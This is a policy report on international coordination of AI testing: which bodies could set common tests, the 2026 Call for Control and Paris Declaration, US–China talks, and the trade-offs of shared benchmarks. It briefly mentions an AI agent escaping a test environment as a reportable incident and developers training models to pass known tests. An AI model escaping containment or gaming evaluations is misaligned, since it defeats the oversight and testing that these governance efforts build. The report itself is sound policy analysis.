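The two sides signed an updated agreement on 2 March 2026 as part of a larger package, but it was not yet in force when MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) reported the signing. It commits Switzerland to keeping its rules aligned with EU law in the sectors it covers, lets Switzerland take part in EU market surveillance and provides for arbitration. These provisions address the last two conditions for recognition, legal meaning and trust in follow-up. They could make it easier to add AI later, but the Federal Council's summary does not mention AI. In October 2026 Switzerland still had no general AI law and planned to consult on a bill in spring 2027. That bill will implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, which lacks the AI Act's detailed product requirements, so the bill alone would not spare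 the doll's maker a second assessment.

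## Who should set common tests, and whether there should be any

Before governments can accept one another's test results, someone has to write the tests. The OECD organised this work for chemicals, and there are at least six candidates to do the same for AI.

| Candidate | Mandate | Members | Technical capacity | Speed | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The International Network | Coordinates work on measurement, but cannot bind anyone | Nine countries and the EU | High, because its members test frontier models | 20 months to its first guidance | China, India and most other countries |
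| ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI | Writes voluntary technical standards | 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024 | Strong on standards, weaker on frontier AI | Slow | The EU as a body, though China takes part in ISO and IEC |
| OECD | Adopts Recommendations and could adopt binding Decisions | 38 countries, plus others that sign up to particular texts | Strong on policy and definitions, but it does not test AI models | Ten years to a binding Decision on chemicals | China and most poorer countries |
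| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Discuss policy and assess evidence | 193 states in the Dialogue, 40 experts on the panel | Scientific advice, but no testing | Ten months between the first two Dialogues | No UN member, though many lack testers |
| A new institution | Whatever its founders agree | Undecided | None yet | Probably years | Depends on whether China and the United States join |
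| Industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Develop companies' own voluntary practices | Major AI developers | High, with direct access to models | Potentially fast | Governments, users and the people AI affects |

The candidates that know most about testing frontier models have narrow memberships. The Network's institutes regularly test these models, but China has no say in their guidance, which members don't have to follow. The Frontier Model Forum could probably move faster because its companies can examine their own models whenever they like, but those companies would be setting the tests for their own models.

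China takes part in ISO and IEC. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) expects institutes to improve and speed up the work of such bodies by contributing expertise and money. But each country has only one representative in ISO, usually its national standards body, so an institute would have to advise that body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* warns that delegations with little AI expertise may depend on companies for it, which is a good reason to involve the institutes.

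The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes standards. The same paper describes ISO and IEC as more promising, citing criticism that the ITU's loose procedures had let through poor or politically motivated proposals and driven away some major American companies.

The OECD's strongest qualification is its experience with chemicals, so it would be better suited to writing rules on when one country must accept another's data than to writing test questions. The system would exclude China unless the OECD opened it to non-members, as it eventually did for chemicals.

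### Three groups of countries

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three groups of countries in which institutes could help to set standards. It rates each group on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would trust its work and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of what it could write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
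| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of the ISO/IEC subcommittee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements. The Network's record gives some idea of how well they have held up, because its members are the Seoul group plus Kenya, but without Germany and Italy. It has run joint tests and written guidance but has not set a safety threshold, although according to the paper like-minded countries could do so. Its raters even disagreed about whether an agent may give a doctor a patient's name. Having similar political systems may not be enough for countries to agree on a common pass mark.

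The paper expects the groups to complement one another. The Seoul group could draft a standard and submit it to the ISO/IEC subcommittee. For example, the Network could develop a test for companion chatbots, correct it after a joint exercise and then let Brazil, China and India propose changes. This would be faster than starting with 39 delegations. But the countries that joined at the end would receive a draft in which others had already chosen the harms to test for.

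### The UN Dialogue and the Call for Control

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. About 1,500 delegates attended its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. The meeting's four priorities were AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in countries' capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, but its account of the outcome does not mention a common test.

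The week before, the OECD (2026) had submitted a contribution offering to help make countries' approaches interoperable. This was consistent with Sheehan's earlier statement that the OECD did not want identical regulation everywhere.

Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai AI research institute and sits on the UN's scientific panel, told the meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. He said AI agents were widening the gap, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He also praised China's efforts to help through the UN, which is unsurprising from the head of a Chinese institute. But the gap he described is real, and Kenya is still the only African country in the Network. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

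On 21 September, Norway and Finland led a group of governments that wanted stronger measures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
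- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Britain, China, France, India, Japan and the United States had not signed by then. By October the total had passed 30.

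### The Paris Declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November. In the resulting Paris Declaration, the signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a public repository, which could hold protocols for adversarial testing, benchmarking tools and test results. They also recognised that the Network can help make results comparable.

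The list of signatories changed within a day. The table compares the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the one the Dutch government published on 10 November.

| | Canada's list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
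| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None listed |

The wording changed too. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

Of the Network's ten members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. Canada had also signed the Call for Control in September, as had Australia, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. South Korea and the United States signed neither. Google and Meta are missing from both versions of the list of Paris signatories.

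Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, although the September one, the Call for Control, is tougher and demands mandatory testing before release. In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. The softer language on testing may have been needed to get companies to sign.

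The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment could have a real effect in the EU, but it adds little where authorities have set no standards.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The complaint is fair because the text sets no deadline for the common framework and no penalty for companies that ignore it, and it puts no organisation in charge of the repository. A first edition of the repository would be better evidence of the signatories' commitment than more signatures.

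Britain wants to continue the work when it chairs the G20 group of major economies, which includes China and the United States. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain plans to raise the issue of international AI standards there in 2027. On 12 November, Britain also agreed with Norway that UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice on testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but such arrangements could spread the Network's methods to non-member countries.

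### The United States and China

The United States belongs to the Network and tests models through voluntary agreements with companies, but signed neither the September nor the November text. Its 2025 strategy relied on private enterprise and alliances among democracies, while China emphasised state control and worked through multilateral bodies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*.

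Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reports that in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Just Security points out that China thus presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation, in contrast to American export controls, but also finds the two countries' policies converging in some areas. China's position has an advantage for countries outside the Network, which would have a vote in the UN or in an organisation they helped to found.

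The United States and China have also talked directly. Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the two governments' discussion of AI more pragmatic. In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

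Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should always stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

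The incident channel resembles the incident-response work that *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggested for these two countries in 2024. It requires much less agreement than a common test. The governments have to decide which events to report, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, but neither has to let the other examine its models.

Other countries can test Chinese models without China's help, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But Chinese regulators have little reason to act on the results of a test they didn't help write. They already have their own tests and pass rates, so they would need some further benefit from a common test, such as easier access to foreign markets for Chinese companies.

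### Arguments for and against common tests

Cost is the simplest argument for common tests. A company that has to pass different tests in ten countries pays for all ten, which is harder for a start-up than for Google. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site in July 2026 but not necessarily reflecting the organisation's official views, argues that standardised evaluations would reduce costs and help new companies enter the market. Countries could still differ on whether testing is compulsory. Countries without an institute would gain more, because they could use tests they could not have developed themselves.

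Opponents can reply that governments will agree only on a weak test. Suppose five governments would tolerate failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% in a companion chatbot, and each refuses a limit stricter than its own. The strictest limit all five can accept is 8%. They can avoid a weak common limit by agreeing on how to measure failures and letting each country set its own limit, as governments do with chemicals. They could also agree on a minimum and let any country demand more. Companies would probably then argue that the minimum was enough, so a government that wanted a stricter limit would need to defend it.

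A common test can also give every country the same blind spot. If a test has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault and all countries rely on it, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds the fault. If three countries use unrelated tests that are each equally likely to miss it, the chance that all three do so is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Real tests are rarely unrelated, since many institutes use the same public benchmarks, but this is still a good reason to keep some variety. Korea and Singapore kept part of this benefit when they tested for data leaks using shared scenarios but separate test environments.

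Developers also have more reason to train a model to pass a test that counts in 30 countries than one that counts in a single country. Testers usually address this by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. The Paris signatories will have to reconcile this secrecy with their public repository. A published protocol for adversarial testing would help a new institute in Sierra Leone, but it would also help developers prepare for the test. The signatories could publish their methods and retired questions, and let trusted institutes hold the current questions.

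Agreeing too early could leave countries with an outdated test. The model in the Network's 2024 pilot had already nearly mastered the school mathematics problems. If governments had written that benchmark into an international standard, it would now be almost useless for telling leading models apart. On the usual five-year revision cycle, a committee could take until 2029 to replace it. Governments can reduce this risk by standardising what changes slowly, such as how to report attempts and uncertainty, and by giving each set of questions an expiry date. The roadmap also points to NIST's "Zero Draft" project, which aims to help standards get written faster.

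The objection that common tests are undemocratic is harder to answer. Whoever writes a test decides which answers count as harmful and which groups to compare, and these are often political choices. A national parliament can overrule its own regulator, but it can't easily change a test that 30 governments negotiated. Supporters can reply that no parliament has to adopt the test, but if a small country refuses, companies there that need the certificate to export could lose their customers.

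### A common core with local additions

The roadmap recommends standardising evaluations while adapting them to different languages, cultures, uses and norms. It notes that several companies promised at the 2026 AI summit in India to improve multilingual and contextual evaluations. One way to balance standardisation with local adaptation is to give every country the same core test and let each add its own questions.

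The table shows how Kenya and France could do this for a companion chatbot. The details and results are invented.

| Part of the test | Common core | Local addition |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000, translated and checked by native speakers | 300 by local writers, with slang and references to local life |
| Attempts | One per conversation | One per conversation |
| Scoring rule | The chatbot offers help and gives no dangerous advice | It also suggests a service that exists in the country |
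| Pass mark | None | Each government sets its own |

Suppose the chatbot fails 2% of the core conversations in both countries, but fails 12% of the local conversations in Kenya and only 3% in France. It handles the shared situations about equally well, but has a serious problem with Kenya's local ones. A single average would hide much of this problem, because Kenya's combined failure rate would be 4.3% (56 of 1,300 conversations). The institutes should therefore report the two results separately.

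The size of the common core should depend on the harm being tested. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that existing benchmarks differ less on fraud than on political content, so a fraud test could have a large core and a political content test a small one. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could be almost entirely common, since the weapon would be equally dangerous everywhere, though fewer institutes could see the questions.

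A core with additions answers much of the objection about democracy, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the core. If the Network does so without China, India or most of Africa, those countries may see the core as a test written by others and their own additions as an afterthought. Testing would also become expensive again if countries kept adding questions. If 30 countries each added 300 local conversations, a company tested in all of them would have to pass 9,000 conversations as well as the core.

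### One institution or a network

Supporters of common tests disagree about whether a single institution should run them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards and check whether countries follow them.

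Belfield wants this agency to grow out of existing cooperation. Institutes would begin by evaluating frontier models and developing the Network, and participants in AI summits would then agree on safeguards. Later, the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement could make countries cooperate by allowing only those that met the agency's requirements to import advanced chips.

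The plan is attractive because it has a means of enforcement, which the Network and the Paris Declaration lack, but it has two large weaknesses. China already objects to American export controls and may not join an agency that relies on similar ones, though access to chips would give it a reason to. The plan also depends on AI progress continuing to require huge amounts of computing power, which inspectors can find. Belfield acknowledges that much more efficient training methods would weaken the case for it, since a developer could then build a dangerous model in a data centre too small to attract attention.

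In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the Call for Control's demand for testing but doubts that a new central institution is the answer. He points out that nobody runs the internet as a whole. One organisation writes technical standards, another coordinates domain names and other identifiers, and regional registries manage numerical addresses.

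Komaitis's best example is internet security. The Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, and the response was disorganised. A coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST helped them share information. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in a similar way, so that an evaluator in Nairobi can find problems with language or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would need common standards, accreditation, secure ways to share information and controlled access to models.

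This comparison is weakest on access. A response team in 1990 could examine an attack on its own network, but an institute in Nairobi can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Komaitis recognises that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. Institutes in a network could share whatever access they had, but only governments with power over the developers could require them to give more, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

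Both proposals also need some of the same groundwork. Suppose states agree to meet whenever a model succeeds in 60% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The British institute measures 63% and the Singaporean institute 57%. The gap might come from the software that reads the model's answers, as a gap in the Network's 2024 pilot did. A central institution could have the authority to decide which figure counted, whereas a network would have to persuade both institutes to compare records and repeat the test. Either way, someone would first have to find the cause of the gap. The pilot teams did so, but no government was waiting for their result to decide whether to stop a release.
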